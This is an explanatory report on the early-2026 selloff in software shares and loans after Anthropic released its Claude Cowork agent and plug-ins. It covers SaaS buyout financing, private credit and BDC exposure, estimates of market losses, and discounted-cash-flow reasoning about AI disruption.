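# Software Shares and Software Debt in the February 2026 AI Selloff

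## How are software companies financed, and who holds their shares and loans?

In early February 2026, investors sold the shares, bonds and loans of software companies, fearing that AI agents would take over work done by those companies' products. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, using files and other programs. The selling was sharpest from 3 to 5 February and continued in waves through the month. On 30 January, the AI company Anthropic had announced plug-ins for its agent Claude Cowork, and MSCI's *Run Risk or Rational Repricing?* (2026) dates the fall in listed lending funds from that announcement. Software shares lost almost 30% between October 2025 and February 2026, according to *Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption* (2026), a note from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks.

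Lenders had money at stake as well as shareholders. Software companies had been borrowing for a decade, mostly to finance their own buyouts, and much of that debt is held by funds that invest for insurers, pension schemes and, increasingly, private savers.

### Why subscriptions attracted shareholders and lenders

Software as a service (SaaS) is software that customers subscribe to and use over the internet. The price often depends on the number of users. For example, suppose an imaginary company, Quillmere, sells payroll and staff-rota software to hotel chains. A chain with 400 employees on the system pays a yearly fee for each of them until it cancels.

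Few software customers cancel. *Software Lending and the Recurring Revenue Premium*, an article in the lenders' trade magazine ABF Journal, cites a survey of more than 100 private SaaS companies in which existing customers renewed 86% of the previous year's revenue in 2023, and the rate was expected to be near 90% in future. If a company loses a tenth of its customers a year, the average customer stays for about ten years. Price rises and extra purchases by the remaining customers more than made up for the losses, so the typical company in the survey would have grown slightly without any new customers.

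Once its programmers have written the software, Quillmere can serve one more hotel at very little cost, and it needs no factories or inventory. Switching to another supplier is also a nuisance for the customer, who would have to move years of pay records and retrain staff. Avalos, Cornelli and Eren (2026) write in *AI disruption in private credit* that recurring revenue, high margins and low capital needs attracted lenders.

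Shareholders gain when a company grows, and in 2021 and 2022 software companies were growing by more than 20% a year. Lenders get back only the loan and interest however well the company does, so they care more about cash arriving every quarter. Subscriptions seemed to offer both growth and regular cash. Avalos and colleagues found that by the end of 2021 investors valued software shares well above those of other technology companies. That premium had become a discount by the end of 2025, before the February rout began.

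### Listed companies and private ones

Microsoft and Salesforce are listed companies, so anyone can buy their shares. The main holders are pension funds, mutual funds, index funds and individuals. Many investors buy a basket of shares through an exchange-traded fund such as the iShares software ETF (IGV), which holds North American software shares and is a common gauge of the sector. Listed companies publish accounts every quarter, and their share prices change by the second.

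Companies of this size can fund most of their spending from customer payments. The largest technology groups borrow mainly in the corporate bond market, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that listed American companies were generally well able to service their debts, but that riskier private companies with floating-rate loans were less able to do so.

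Those private companies owe most of the risky software debt. *AI‑led software selloff may pose risk...* (Siddarth S, 2026), a Reuters report, cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that private companies account for more than 80% of software loans, and companies with a private equity owner for nearly 78%. Half of the loans are rated B-minus or lower, at least six steps below the lowest investment-grade rating. So the shares and the loans that fell in February came mostly from different companies. Their values are connected because a private equity owner usually hopes to sell its company to a listed rival or on the stock market, and the prices of listed software companies indicate what it might get.

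### A buyout, step by step

Suppose Quillmere collects $500 million a year in subscriptions and has $150 million left after its running costs. That $150 million is its EBITDA, or earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation. A private equity firm, which raises money from large investors to buy whole companies and sell them some years later, agrees to buy Quillmere for $3 billion, or 20 times EBITDA. The firm's fund puts in $2 billion, and Quillmere borrows the other $1 billion through an $800 million loan and $200 million of bonds. Quillmere alone owes this debt, so unpaid lenders have no claim on the private equity firm's other companies.

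Deals of this kind were common when interest rates were low. Struta (2026), writing for S&P Global, counted more than 450 software companies that private equity firms bought in 2021, for a total of $101 billion. Debt could cover as much as half of the price, and it covered nearly half when Thoma Bravo bought Dayforce, a maker of personnel software, for $12.7 billion.

Quillmere's $800 million is a leveraged loan, which is a floating-rate loan to a company that already has a lot of debt or a low credit rating. Investors can trade the loan at a price quoted in cents per dollar of debt. Its interest rate is a benchmark that moves with central bank policy, say 4%, plus a spread that compensates lenders for risk, say 5 percentage points. At 9%, the loan costs $72 million a year, and if the bonds pay 10%, they cost another $20 million. That leaves $58 million of the $150 million for taxes, investment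 and mistakes.

Actual spreads vary. Vukelj (2026), in *Private Credit*, gives 4.75 points for the merger of two sales-software companies, Highspot and Seismic, and 6.5 points for Calero. Lenders considered Calero's expense-management software easier for AI to displace.

Some software companies borrow without any earnings. If Quillmere spent its whole $150 million on recruiting new customers, a lender could base the loan's size on its annual recurring revenue instead. ABF Journal gives the example of a loan equal to twice the yearly subscriptions, which for Quillmere would again be $1 billion. The contract would typically require the company to reach a set level of earnings, perhaps within two years. Until then, the lender would rely on customers renewing and on the company's ability to stop spending when it has to.

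### Who is paid first

If Quillmere fails, the order of repayment determines who bears the loss. The lenders of the $800 million come first because their loan is secured, which means the contract gives them a claim on the company's assets. Bondholders come next because these bonds are unsecured. The owners receive whatever remains.

If a buyer pays $1.8 billion for the failed company, the lenders and bondholders are repaid in full, and the private equity fund recovers $800 million of its $2 billion. At $900 million, the lenders are still repaid in full, but the bondholders recover half of their money and the fund gets nothing. The lenders lose money only if the price is below $800 million. At $600 million, they would recover 75 cents on the dollar.

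Some companies also have a second-lien loan, whose lenders have a claim on the same assets but are repaid only after the first-lien lenders. A private lender may instead combine senior and junior debt into one "unitranche" loan at a single blended rate. Zou (2026), in *Private Credit Markets*, a survey of the academic research, reports that 79% of direct lenders' loans carry a claim on all of the borrower's assets, against fewer than 15% of bank loans. But a software company's assets are mainly code and customer contracts, which are worth much less if the customers are leaving.

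Lenders put great weight on the owners' equity, which absorbs losses before the loans do. Marc Lipschultz, co-chief executive of the fund manager Blue Owl, told shareholders in February that its software loans averaged 30% of the borrowers' value, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Private Credit Should Worry About a Singularity in Software Debt* (2026). By his estimate, the borrowers would have to lose more than 70% of their value before lenders lost significant money.

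The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the companies' value, which for a private company is an estimate. Quillmere's debt is a third of its purchase price and 6.7 times its yearly earnings. If buyers paid 10 times earnings for such companies instead of 20, Quillmere would be worth $1.5 billion and the same debt would be two thirds of its value, even if it had lost no customers. Relative to earnings, software companies are among the heavier borrowers. MSCI found that the median technology borrower in private credit had a debt-to-EBITDA ratio 0.4 higher than the median for all borrowers. Bloomberg's *Morgan Stanley Sees Private Credit Default Rates Reaching 8%* (2026) reported that Morgan Stanley's analysts judged software loans to have the highest debt and the lowest interest cover of any major sector.

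If enough investors expect to recover only 75 cents on the dollar from Quillmere's traded loan, its price falls towards 75 cents even while Quillmere is still paying its interest in full. A loan is distressed when its price implies serious doubt about repayment, commonly a price below 80 cents. Struta treats a loan as approaching risky territory at 90 cents. The fall in price does not raise the interest on the existing loan, but it matters when the loan comes due, because companies like Quillmere seldom have the cash to repay and have to borrow again at whatever rate lenders then demand.

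A company short of cash may also ask for payment in kind, in which the lender adds interest to the debt instead of collecting it. If Quillmere paid half of its $72 million loan interest this way, it would keep $36 million in cash this year and owe $836 million at year-end. Payment in kind can be a sign of trouble, but isn't always. Wang and Fischer, in *Octus Private Credit Software Analysis Reveals Almost 30% Exposure to BDCs*, found some payment in kind in about 13% of software loans in September 2025, and in most cases the borrower and lender had agreed to it when they made the loan.

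### Who holds the loans

Quillmere's owners could raise the $800 million in two ways. The first is a syndicated loan, which a bank arranges and sells in pieces to many investors. The main buyers are collateralised loan obligations (CLOs). A CLO buys a pool of leveraged loans, perhaps including $4 million of Quillmere's, and funds the purchase by selling its own bonds, ranked in order of repayment. Holders of the top-ranked bonds accept a low return because lower-ranked holders take losses first. CLOs buy roughly 65 to 70% of American leveraged loans, by Zou's figures. The software borrowers in this market are often large. *Quantifying Software Risk in CLOs* (Li, Weng and Lu, 2026) lists McAfee, the personnel-software maker UKG and the security company Proofpoint among the ten biggest, with an average loan of $3.7 billion.

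The alternative is private credit, in which investment funds lend directly to the company and seldom trade the loan. Private lenders charge more, by about 1.5 percentage points on buyout loans in the first seven months of 2026, according to PitchBook's *Private Credit Monitor* (2026). In return, the borrower gets the loan faster, deals with only a few lenders and gets terms that suit its business. It may also get a bigger loan. From 2013, American regulators discouraged banks from making loans that took a company's debt above six times EBITDA, and Quillmere's debt would exceed that level.

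Doerr (2026) writes in *Financing the digital economy* that private lenders helped finance the shift to digital business after 2020 because they were willing to lend against cash flow and intangible assets. Direct loans to SaaS companies rose from almost $8 billion in 2015 to over $500 billion at the end of 2025, by the count in BIS's March note, and a third of private credit funds had made at least one. More recently, lenders have pulled back. Vukelj puts software at 15% of the money that direct lenders provided to private equity-owned companies in 2026 up to early October, down from peaks of 27% in 2020 and 2022.

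Business development companies (BDCs) are regulated American funds that lend to small and mid-sized companies. They have to report their holdings loan by loan every quarter, while most private credit funds publish little about their loans. Avalos and colleagues count about 170 BDCs, which make about a fifth of all US direct loans. Some are listed on a stock exchange. Investors in unlisted BDCs can leave only by asking the fund for their money, and the fund usually limits total withdrawals to 5% of its value per quarter.

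Suppose a BDC owns $100 million of loans, including $10 million to Quillmere, and borrowed half the money to fund them. Its net asset value, the fund's estimate of what its holdings are worth minus its debts, is $50 million. Because Quillmere's loan hardly trades, the fund's manager has to estimate its value. If the manager marks it down from $10 million to $8 million, net asset value falls to $48 million, so a 2% loss on the loans is a 4% loss for investors. This much borrowing is ordinary for BDCs, which owe about $1 for each dollar of their investors' money, compared with 25 cents for other private debt funds, according to Federal Reserve research reported in EconoTimes' *US private credit vehicles grow to $1.9 trillion in assets, Fed says* (2026).

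### How much software debt there is

Estimates of software's share of BDC investments range from about a fifth to about a third. The highest comes from *Private Credit Software Exposure Hits 32% in Octus’ Q1’26 BDC Portfolio Analysis*, Fischer's review of 175 BDC portfolios for the credit-research firm Octus.

| Lenders | Software debt | Software's share of their loans or investments | Source and date |
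|---|---|---|---|
| All holders of US leveraged loans | $235 billion | 16% | Morgan Stanley, in Siddarth S, February 2026 |
| CLOs that buy syndicated loans | $149 billion | 16% | Li and colleagues, March 2026 |
| CLOs that buy private loans | $17 billion | 21% | Li and colleagues, March 2026 |
| All direct lenders (SaaS only) | over $500 billion | 19% | BIS, end of 2025 |
| BDCs | about $115 billion | 21% | Avalos and colleagues, end of 2025 |
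| BDCs | $153 billion | 29% | Wang and Fischer, September 2025 |
| BDCs | no dollar figure | 32% | Fischer, March 2026 |

The rows overlap, so adding them would double-count some loans: BDCs are direct lenders, and CLOs own most of the leveraged loans. The totals behind the percentages are also imprecise. If $500 billion is 19% of direct loans, direct loans total about $2.6 trillion. But the *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (2026) from the FSB, the international body that coordinates financial regulators, estimates the entire private credit market at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion a year earlier, using a narrow definition.

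Estimates for BDCs differ almost entirely because they define software differently. The dollar amounts and percentages from BIS and from Octus's September count both imply that BDCs hold about $530 billion to $550 billion in total, but Octus counts a third more software in that total. Wang and Fischer include any company that delivers its main service through software, even if the fund lists it under business services or healthcare technology. BIS's economists relied on a data provider's industry labels, and when their colleagues counted only SaaS companies, they got a share of just over 15%.

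BDCs are inconsistent about which investments they label as software. *Private Credit's Software Bet Is Even Bigger Than It Appears* (2026), a Bloomberg News article reprinted by Advisor Perspectives, examines filings by BDCs from seven large managers. It identifies at least 250 investments, worth more than $9 billion, that one or more funds did not label as software even though other lenders, the owners or the borrowers themselves did. Apollo files Kaseya, which sells software for managing computer systems, under specialty retail. Golub lists Restaurant365, which makes restaurant software, under food products. Blue Owl labels at least four companies as software in its technology fund but as something else in its largest listed fund. Managers defend the practice by saying that a company selling only to restaurants depends on how restaurants are doing. Such labels are reasonable for judging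 the risk from a recession, but they hide the software risk that worried investors in February.

Estimates of software's share of leveraged loans also differ. Software makes up about 13% of the Morningstar LSTA index, a standard measure of that market, compared with Morgan Stanley's estimate of 16%. Li and colleagues also find 16% for CLOs, but their figure includes IT and professional services companies such as Sedgwick, which handles insurance claims.

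Classification does not explain every difference in the table. Li and colleagues applied one definition to both kinds of CLO and still found that software made up 16% of the pools of syndicated loans and nearly 21% of the pools of private ones, so private lenders did put a larger share of their money into software.

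## What happened to software shares in January and February 2026?

Software shares had been falling for months before the February rout. Seema Mody (2026) of CNBC reported that the iShares software ETF reached its all-time high in September 2025. The S&P 500 software and services index, which covers only the largest American companies in the sector, peaked in October. By the close on 4 February it was 26% below that peak and had lost nearly 13% in six trading days, according to Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026). The index must have been about 15% below its peak before those six days.

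### January

Anthropic released Claude Cowork on 12 January. In about a week, shares in Intuit, which owns the tax program TurboTax, fell 16%, and shares in Adobe and Salesforce each fell more than 11%, the technology news site The Decoder reported.

January's largest loss came on the 29th and had more to do with the cost of AI than with competition from it. Microsoft had reported record AI spending and slower growth in its cloud business. Its shares fell 10%, their biggest one-day drop since March 2020, according to Semafor's *Tech stocks fall on AI spending jitters* (2026). Bloomberg (2026) put the loss in market value at $357 billion. SAP, the European business software company, fell 15% after its own results, and ServiceNow fell 10%. Bloomberg called ServiceNow's results lacklustre, while CNBC's *Software Stocks Enter Bear Market On AI Disruption Fear* described them as solid and noted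 that they had beaten Wall Street's forecasts.

The ETF fell 5.4% that day, which left it 22% below its high. Traders usually call a fall of 20% or more a bear market. The ETF lost 15% in January, its worst month since 2008, as Reinicke, Easton and Ren reported in *Anthropic AI tool sparks selloff from software to broader market*.

Some investors were betting that software shares would fall. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back at a lower price before returning them, so the amount of shares on loan is a rough measure of such bets. *Short Interest Increases as Software Stocks Reprice* (Chessum, 2026) uses S&P Global's lending data to show that shares on loan in North American software and services companies rose from about 0.6% of the sector's market value in the summer of 2025 to 1.2% on 20 January 2026.

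Hedge funds were also reducing their holdings of software shares. Goldman Sachs, which handles trades for many of these funds, tracks their net exposure, meaning their bets on a rise minus their bets on a fall. *Options traders pile into tech hedges after software rout* (Goyder, 2026) reports that software made up 7% of this net exposure at the start of 2026 and 4.2% at the end of January. By 3 February it was below 3%, down from a peak of about 18% in 2023. One analyst told CNBC that hedge funds were "all net short" software by then, but Goldman's figures were still slightly above zero.

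### 3 February

Anthropic's plug-ins had been out since Friday 30 January, and one of them was for legal work such as reviewing contracts. The sharpest selling began on Tuesday 3 February, in London, before the American market opened. It started with companies that sell information rather than with the big software makers:

- RELX, which sells legal and business information, lost 14%.
- London Stock Exchange Group, which sells financial data as well as running the exchange, lost nearly 13%.
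- Experian, a credit-data company, also fell steeply.

When trading began in North America, Thomson Reuters, owner of the legal database Westlaw, fell nearly 16%, its largest one-day loss on record. LegalZoom, which sells legal services online, fell nearly 20%.

Selling then spread to companies with no particular connection to law. ServiceNow and Salesforce each lost about 7% and Intuit nearly 11% (Lee and Salve, 2026, *Global software stocks extend losses amid fears over AI-led disruption*). The ETF fell 4.6%, its sixth straight daily loss. A basket of American software shares that Goldman Sachs tracks fell 6%, its worst day since the tariff selloff of April 2025. Shares in fund managers and BDCs that lend to software companies also fell.

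Reinicke and colleagues also reported a one-day loss of $285 billion across software, financial services and asset management, a figure that many newspapers repeated. *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, wrongly attributes the whole loss to the S&P software index.

The selling moved to Asia overnight. An index of Indian IT services companies, which install and maintain software for foreign clients, fell about 6% on Wednesday, its worst session in nearly six years. Tata Consultancy Services lost 7% and Infosys 7.3%. These shares had been among India's top gainers a day earlier because the country had announced a trade deal with the United States. Analysts quoted by Fortune (2026) expected AI to shorten the projects that move clients to new systems, slowing IT services companies' growth over the next year or two. In Japan, the IT services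 company TIS lost almost 16%, and in China the business-software maker Kingdee lost more than 12%.

### 4 to 6 February

American software shares fell less on Wednesday. The S&P software index slipped 0.7% and the ETF 1.8%, while Thomson Reuters gained nearly 2%. Chipmakers now did worse than software, with an index of their shares down 4.4%, according to The Edge Singapore. A version of the S&P 500 that gives every company equal weight rose 0.9%, as investors sold technology and bought other shares.

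On Thursday 5 February the S&P software index fell another 4.6%, its seventh loss in a row. Singh and Ahmed, writing for Reuters, listed ServiceNow (down 7.6%), Microsoft (5%) and Salesforce (4.7%) among the large companies that fell most. Thomson Reuters lost 5.6% even though it raised its dividend and its quarterly results were about what analysts expected. In London, however, London Stock Exchange Group and RELX, two of the first companies to fall, rose 5.8% and 2.9%.

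Investors had other worries on Thursday besides AI agents, so not all of that day's losses in software can be attributed to Anthropic. Employers had announced the most job cuts for any January since 2009, and shares in Google's parent, Alphabet, fell after it set out an expensive plan for AI investment. *Rout deepens on Wall Street as tech, crypto slide* (Nazareth, 2026) reported shares down in ten of the S&P 500's eleven industry groups. Bitcoin ended the day down 13%.

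Anthropic also released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, on Thursday and promoted its skill at financial research. FactSet, which sells financial data to investment firms, fell 10%, and S&P Global and Moody's fell sharply, according to *Anthropic's Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff* (Nolan, 2026).

Most other shares rebounded on Friday. Bloomberg's *Stocks Roar Back as Dow Average Hits 50,000 Mark* reported that the S&P 500 rose 2%, its best day since May, and the software ETF rose 3.5%. The ETF had lost 12% over the previous four days, so it still ended the week about 9% down. Thomson Reuters' Canadian shares lost 20% that week, their steepest weekly fall ever. HubSpot, Atlassian and Zscaler, which make marketing, project-management and security software, each lost more than 16%.

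Analysts had raised their forecast for 2026 profit growth at the S&P 500's software and services companies to 19%, from 16% a few months earlier. But investors had become less willing to pay for those profits. Salesforce's shares traded at 14 times its expected yearly profit, compared with an average of 46 times over the previous decade. The sector's sales were a little weaker than the profit forecasts suggest. So far that earnings season, 71% of the S&P 500's software companies had beaten revenue expectations, compared with 85% of technology companies as a whole.

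### Other industries

Over the following week, investors began selling shares in companies that don't make software. Insurance brokers fell first, then wealth managers and property brokers, according to Steve Sosnick of Interactive Brokers in Bloomberg's *Nasdaq 100 Sinks 2% as AI Jitters Roil Wall Street*. By 12 February, investors were also worried about logistics and commercial property. The software ETF lost 2.7% that day. AppLovin, whose software places advertisements in mobile apps, fell 19.7% despite reporting a higher profit than analysts had expected, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune.

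Some of the day's losses had other causes. Cisco, which makes network equipment, fell 12% because expensive memory chips were reducing its margins. Gold and silver also fell.

### The Citrini post and the bounce

On Sunday 22 February, Citrini Research published a post titled "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". According to TheStreet Pro, it describes imagined events from 2026 to June 2028, in which AI damages the labour market and then consumers. Unemployment reaches 10% in this scenario. Citrini wrote in the preface that the sole intent was "modelling a scenario that's been relatively underexplored", The Edge Singapore reported. Some coverage still treated the post as a prediction. Oninvest's *A new wave of soft-apocalypse and fears over duties* called it a study claiming that the AI boom could cause 10% unemployment.

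On Monday the software ETF fell 4.8%. DoorDash, American Express, KKR and Blackstone each lost at least 6%. Uber, Mastercard, Visa, Capital One and Apollo, all of which the post had mentioned, lost 4% or more. The same bad news seldom affects food delivery, payment cards and private lending, so the post probably moved these shares.

It explains less about the day's other falls. IBM lost 13% in its worst day since October 2000, after Anthropic said that its programming tool Claude Code could help modernise COBOL, an old language used mainly on IBM computers. CrowdStrike, a security company, lost almost 10%. The previous Friday, Anthropic had announced a tool for finding security flaws, and other security shares had already fallen on that news. Datadog, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, lost 11%, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update*.

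Nazareth, in *Stocks hit by AI-disruption fears as IBM tumbles*, named both AI and uncertainty over tariffs as reasons for the S&P 500's 1% loss. The Supreme Court had struck down President Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs on Friday, and the White House had responded with plans for a 15% tariff on all imports.

Software shares rose on 24 February after Anthropic announced new plug-ins that connect Cowork to products from Salesforce, Intuit, Docusign and FactSet instead of bypassing them. The analyst Adam Crisafulli, quoted in Bloomberg's *Tech Stocks Power Gains After AI-Fueled Selloff*, credited the rally to Anthropic's "we're here to help, not hurt" message. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies, many of them technology firms, gained 1.1%. Software shares were still far below their early January level. The S&P software index had lost 25% between the release of Cowork and 23 February.

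### How much did investors lose?

Bloomberg published the most quoted account of the rout, *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI's path* (Ford and Reinicke, 2026), on the morning of 5 February, before American trading opened. Ford and Reinicke reported that the "stocks, bonds and loans of companies big and small across Silicon Valley" had lost hundreds of billions of dollars in value over two days, presumably 3 and 4 February, and that the companies in the iShares software ETF had lost almost $1 trillion over seven days.

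The first of those figures combines shares and debt, and the article doesn't break it down. Loans can only have been a small part of it. Morgan Stanley estimated that software companies in the American leveraged loan market owed $235 billion in total. A loss of 5 cents on the dollar across all those loans would have come to about $12 billion. Ford and Reinicke give one separate figure for debt, $17.7 billion of technology loans that had become distressed over four weeks, but this is the size of the loans, not the losses on them.

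The other reported totals cover different dates and companies. Two are about $2 trillion. Goyder reported that Goldman's software basket had fallen by that amount from its 2025 highs, a drop of roughly 30%. Pringle (2026), in *Trillion-dollar AI market wipeout...*, cited a similar figure from JPMorgan.

| Loss in market value | Period | Companies covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $285 billion | 3 February | Software, financial services and asset management | Reinicke and colleagues |
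| $611 billion | 2 to 6 February | 164 companies in the same three sectors | Bloomberg |
| About $830 billion | 28 January to 4 February (six trading days) | S&P 500 software and services index | Reuters |
| About $1 trillion | 28 January to 5 February (seven trading days) | S&P 500 software and services index | Singh and Ahmed |
| Almost $1 trillion | Seven days to 4 February | Companies in the iShares software ETF | Ford and Reinicke |
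| More than $1 trillion | 28 January to 5 February | Nasdaq 100 | Nazareth |
| About $2 trillion | 2025 highs to 4 February | Goldman Sachs software basket | Goyder |
| About $2 trillion | No start date, to about 13 February | Software companies | JPMorgan, in Pringle |

Adding these totals up would count the same losses several times. The $830 billion and the $1 trillion for the S&P index are the same running total, measured one day apart. Most of the rows also share companies. Microsoft belongs to the S&P index, the ETF and the Nasdaq 100, so the $357 billion it lost on 29 January is in at least four of the totals. That loss equals 43% of the $830 billion, and it came a day before Anthropic announced the plug-ins.

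The $2 trillion figures are larger mainly because they count losses from an earlier date. Pringle's article presents JPMorgan's total as a result of the recent selling, but the S&P index lost only about half as much between 28 January and 5 February. Goldman's basket had been losing value since 2025.

Ford and Reinicke's $1 trillion is the fall in the combined market value of all the companies whose shares the ETF holds. A company's market value is its share price multiplied by the number of its shares, whoever owns them, so none of these amounts is money that left the ETF. The ETF owns only a small fraction of each company. If it had owned one in every thousand Microsoft shares on 29 January, it would have lost $357 million that day, and Microsoft's other shareholders would have lost the rest of the $357 billion. The fund's iShares page lists 116.75 million ETF shares worth $100.47 each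 on 2 December 2026, or about $11.7 billion altogether. The fund would have to be about 85 times larger to lose $1 trillion.

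## Why would AI agents make software companies worth less?

### What Anthropic released

Anthropic released Claude Cowork on 12 January as a "research preview", an early version for customers to try. It grew out of Claude Code, an agent for programmers that customers had begun using for other office work. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) explains that a user gives the agent access to a folder and sets it a task, such as turning screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses. The agent plans the steps, carries them out and saves the finished file. Anthropic warned that Cowork could delete files if told to, and that attackers might plant text on the internet to change its plans.

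At first Cowork ran only on Macs and was available only to subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month, as Willison (2026) noted in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*. Within two weeks Anthropic had opened it to $20 subscribers and business customers. The Windows version came out on 10 February, a week after the sharpest selling.

Each of the 11 plug-ins released on 30 January prepared the agent for a particular job, using a set of files that contained instructions, commands and links to other programs. Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins* lists sales, finance, marketing, customer support and legal work among these jobs. Any paying Claude user could install and edit the plug-ins.

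The legal plug-in was for in-house lawyers, who first wrote down their usual negotiating positions in a "playbook". Under the sample playbook, a cap on liability of between 6 and 24 months of fees was acceptable, and any contract with no cap went to a senior lawyer. The agent then compared each clause of a contract with the playbook, marked it green, yellow or red, and suggested new wording. It could also sort incoming non-disclosure agreements and draft replies to routine requests. Anthropic's documentation, *Legal Productivity Plugin*, states that the plug-in "assists with legal workflows but does not provide legal advice", and that licensed attorneys should review its analysis before anyone relies on it. The sample positions reflected American law, so companies elsewhere had to rewrite them.

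The documentation named ready-made connections to office products such as Slack, Microsoft 365 and Atlassian's project tracker, so the plug-in worked with software from one of the companies whose shares fell furthest that week. None of them linked to a database of court decisions like Thomson Reuters' Westlaw.

Legal departments disagreed about the plug-in's value. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026) quotes Mark Allen, who runs legal operations at the property company Zillow, on some existing legal software: "You pay a lot of money for glorified prompts". Sheena Ferrari, who had done similar work at Zendesk and Snap, said she would have to hire someone to set up the plug-in. The companies most directly exposed sold basic contract review, and few were publicly traded.

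Investors were therefore selling mostly because of what Anthropic might release next. Andy Wishart of the contract-software company Agiloft told Bloomberg Law that he considered the plug-in a first version and expected more. In May, Anthropic released 12 more legal plug-ins and over 20 connectors to software that lawyers already used (Anthropic, *Claude per il settore legale*, 2026).

### How AI could reduce software profits

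Software companies that charge per user lose revenue when their customers employ fewer people. If AI takes over bookings and phone calls, a hotel chain with 400 employees may need only 360, and it will pay Quillmere, the imaginary payroll-software company, for 40 fewer users even if it still likes the software. If every customer cut its users by the same 10%, Quillmere's revenue would fall from $500 million to $450 million. Its programmers and computers would still cost about the same. If the whole $50 million came out of its $150 million of earnings, Quillmere would have $100 million left to pay $92 million of interest.

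Morgan Stanley's software analysts put this risk first among the three they described in February, according to *Marc Andreessen made a dire software prediction 15 years ago* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* (Dubach, 2026) gives the example of the payments company Klarna, which used an OpenAI-based chatbot for work that had previously required 700 people.

Customers could also build their own tools. AI agents can write programs from a description in ordinary English, a practice known as "vibe coding". A hotel chain might have an agent write a simple rota program, then cancel that part of its Quillmere subscription. Even if it never did, it could threaten to when the contract came up for renewal.

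Morgan Stanley's third risk was that AI companies would sell directly to the same customers. Employees might then ask Claude to arrange the rota and never open Quillmere's program, but Claude would still fetch the data from it. Matthew Martino, an analyst quoted in Goldman Sachs' *Which Software Companies Will Benefit from AI?* (2026), described the fear that software platforms could become "passive data stores". Customers would keep paying for storage, but Quillmere would find it harder to raise prices or sell them extra features.

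New software companies could do similar damage. If a small team with AI agents can produce a decent payroll program in a few months, Quillmere will face more competitors. If it has to cut prices by 10% to keep its customers, it again loses $50 million of revenue, but this time it has just as many users to serve. *AI Impact on Software* (2026), a summary of a Goldman Sachs report posted on a forum of CFA UK, a body for investment professionals, predicts that AI will enlarge the software industry while reducing profit margins in parts of it. So software companies' shareholders could do badly even if customers buy more software.

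### How a small change in growth lowers the value

These effects would mostly arrive over years, but a company's value depends on all the cash it will ever generate. Suppose it generates cash flow C next year, the cash grows at a constant rate g for ever, and investors require a yearly return r. A payment further in the future is worth less today, so each year's cash is divided by a larger number:

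value = C/(1 + r) + C(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + C(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + … = C/(r − g)

With a required return of 9% and growth of 5%, the company is worth 1/0.04, or 25 times next year's cash flow. If investors lower their growth forecast to 3.5%, it is worth 1/0.055, or about 18 times. That is a fall of 27% with no change in current profit. For a company expected to generate $100 million next year, almost all of the loss is in the distant future:

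| Value today of cash arriving in | 5% growth | 3.5% growth |
|---|---|---|
| The next ten years | $780 million | $735 million |
| All later years | $1,720 million | $1,083 million |
| Total | $2,500 million | $1,818 million |

This is how software shares could fall while analysts were raising their profit forecasts. For the same reason, slow adoption of AI protects shareholders only partly. If growth stayed at 5% for another ten years and then dropped to 3.5%, the company would still be worth 19% less today.

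Goldman Sachs has made similar estimates for real companies. It attributes about 75% of the S&P 500's equity value to profits more than ten years away, according to GMT Eight's *AI Disruption Reshapes US Equity Valuations* (2026). The news site teiss, citing the same research, reported that a one-percentage-point cut in long-term growth would lower the value of S&P 500 companies by about 15%, and of fast-growing ones by about 29%.

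The formula has several limits:

- Growth has to stay below the required return. At their peak, software share prices implied revenue growth of 15 to 20% a year in the medium term, by Goldman's estimate, and the formula would give a negative value for a company growing that fast for ever. Analysts forecast the fast years one by one and use the formula only for the slower years afterwards.
- Small changes in the inputs have large effects. If growth had started at 7%, the same cut of 1.5 points would have lowered the multiple from 50 to 29, a fall of 43%.
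- Some software companies have hardly any cash flow to put into it. Investors usually value them at a multiple of revenue instead, as Clouded Judgement's *Build vs Buy* (2026) explains. The median listed software company keeps only 5% of its revenue as profit, according to a comment in AdvisorAnalyst's *SaaSpocalypse… or Just the Next Phase of Software?* (2026), so there is little to support the share price once investors stop believing in growth.
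- A lower price doesn't reveal which input changed. Investors who are less sure of the future may demand a higher return, and raising it from 9% to 10% lowers the multiple from 25 to 20 even if expected growth stays at 5%.

The result is also the value of the whole company, including the part financed by debt. If Quillmere's $3 billion value fell by 27%, it would still owe $1 billion, so the owners' share would fall by 41%.

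### Why many analysts thought the fear was exaggerated

Much of the opposing case concerns data. A hotel chain's pay records, tax filings and approvals are in Quillmere's system, and an agent that runs the payroll has to read and update them there. Dubach quotes the research firm PitchBook, which compared replacing such a system to "open-heart surgery". TechCentral reported that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that AI would use existing software tools instead of rebuilding them, and called the idea of their decline "the most illogical thing in the world". Martino expected agents to increase the need for data management and security software.

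These are good reasons to think that customers will keep Quillmere's database, but weaker reasons to think that Quillmere will keep its profit margin, because even a "passive data store" holds the records.

A company that writes its own software also has to maintain it. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) cites a common estimate that running, maintaining and improving a program makes up 60 to 80% of its lifetime cost. If writing it is 30% of the cost and AI makes that part 80% cheaper, the customer saves only 24% overall. Quillmere can also spread its upkeep across all its customers. When a payroll tax changes, it updates one program, while every hotel chain with its own program has to make the change itself and answer for any mistakes. According to *What Wall Street Gets Wrong About SaaS* (Wong, 2026), JPMorgan analyst Mark Murphy also called it "illogical" to expect every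 company to write and maintain its own products.

But the maintenance estimate comes from works published between 1980 and 2002. Klotz lists finding and fixing faults among agents' emerging abilities, and this would make upkeep cheaper too. He concludes that companies will mostly keep buying regulated and critical systems, and that it makes most sense to build simple utilities and programs that set a company apart from its competitors. By that reasoning, Quillmere's payroll software would be less likely than its rota software to be replaced by something built in-house.

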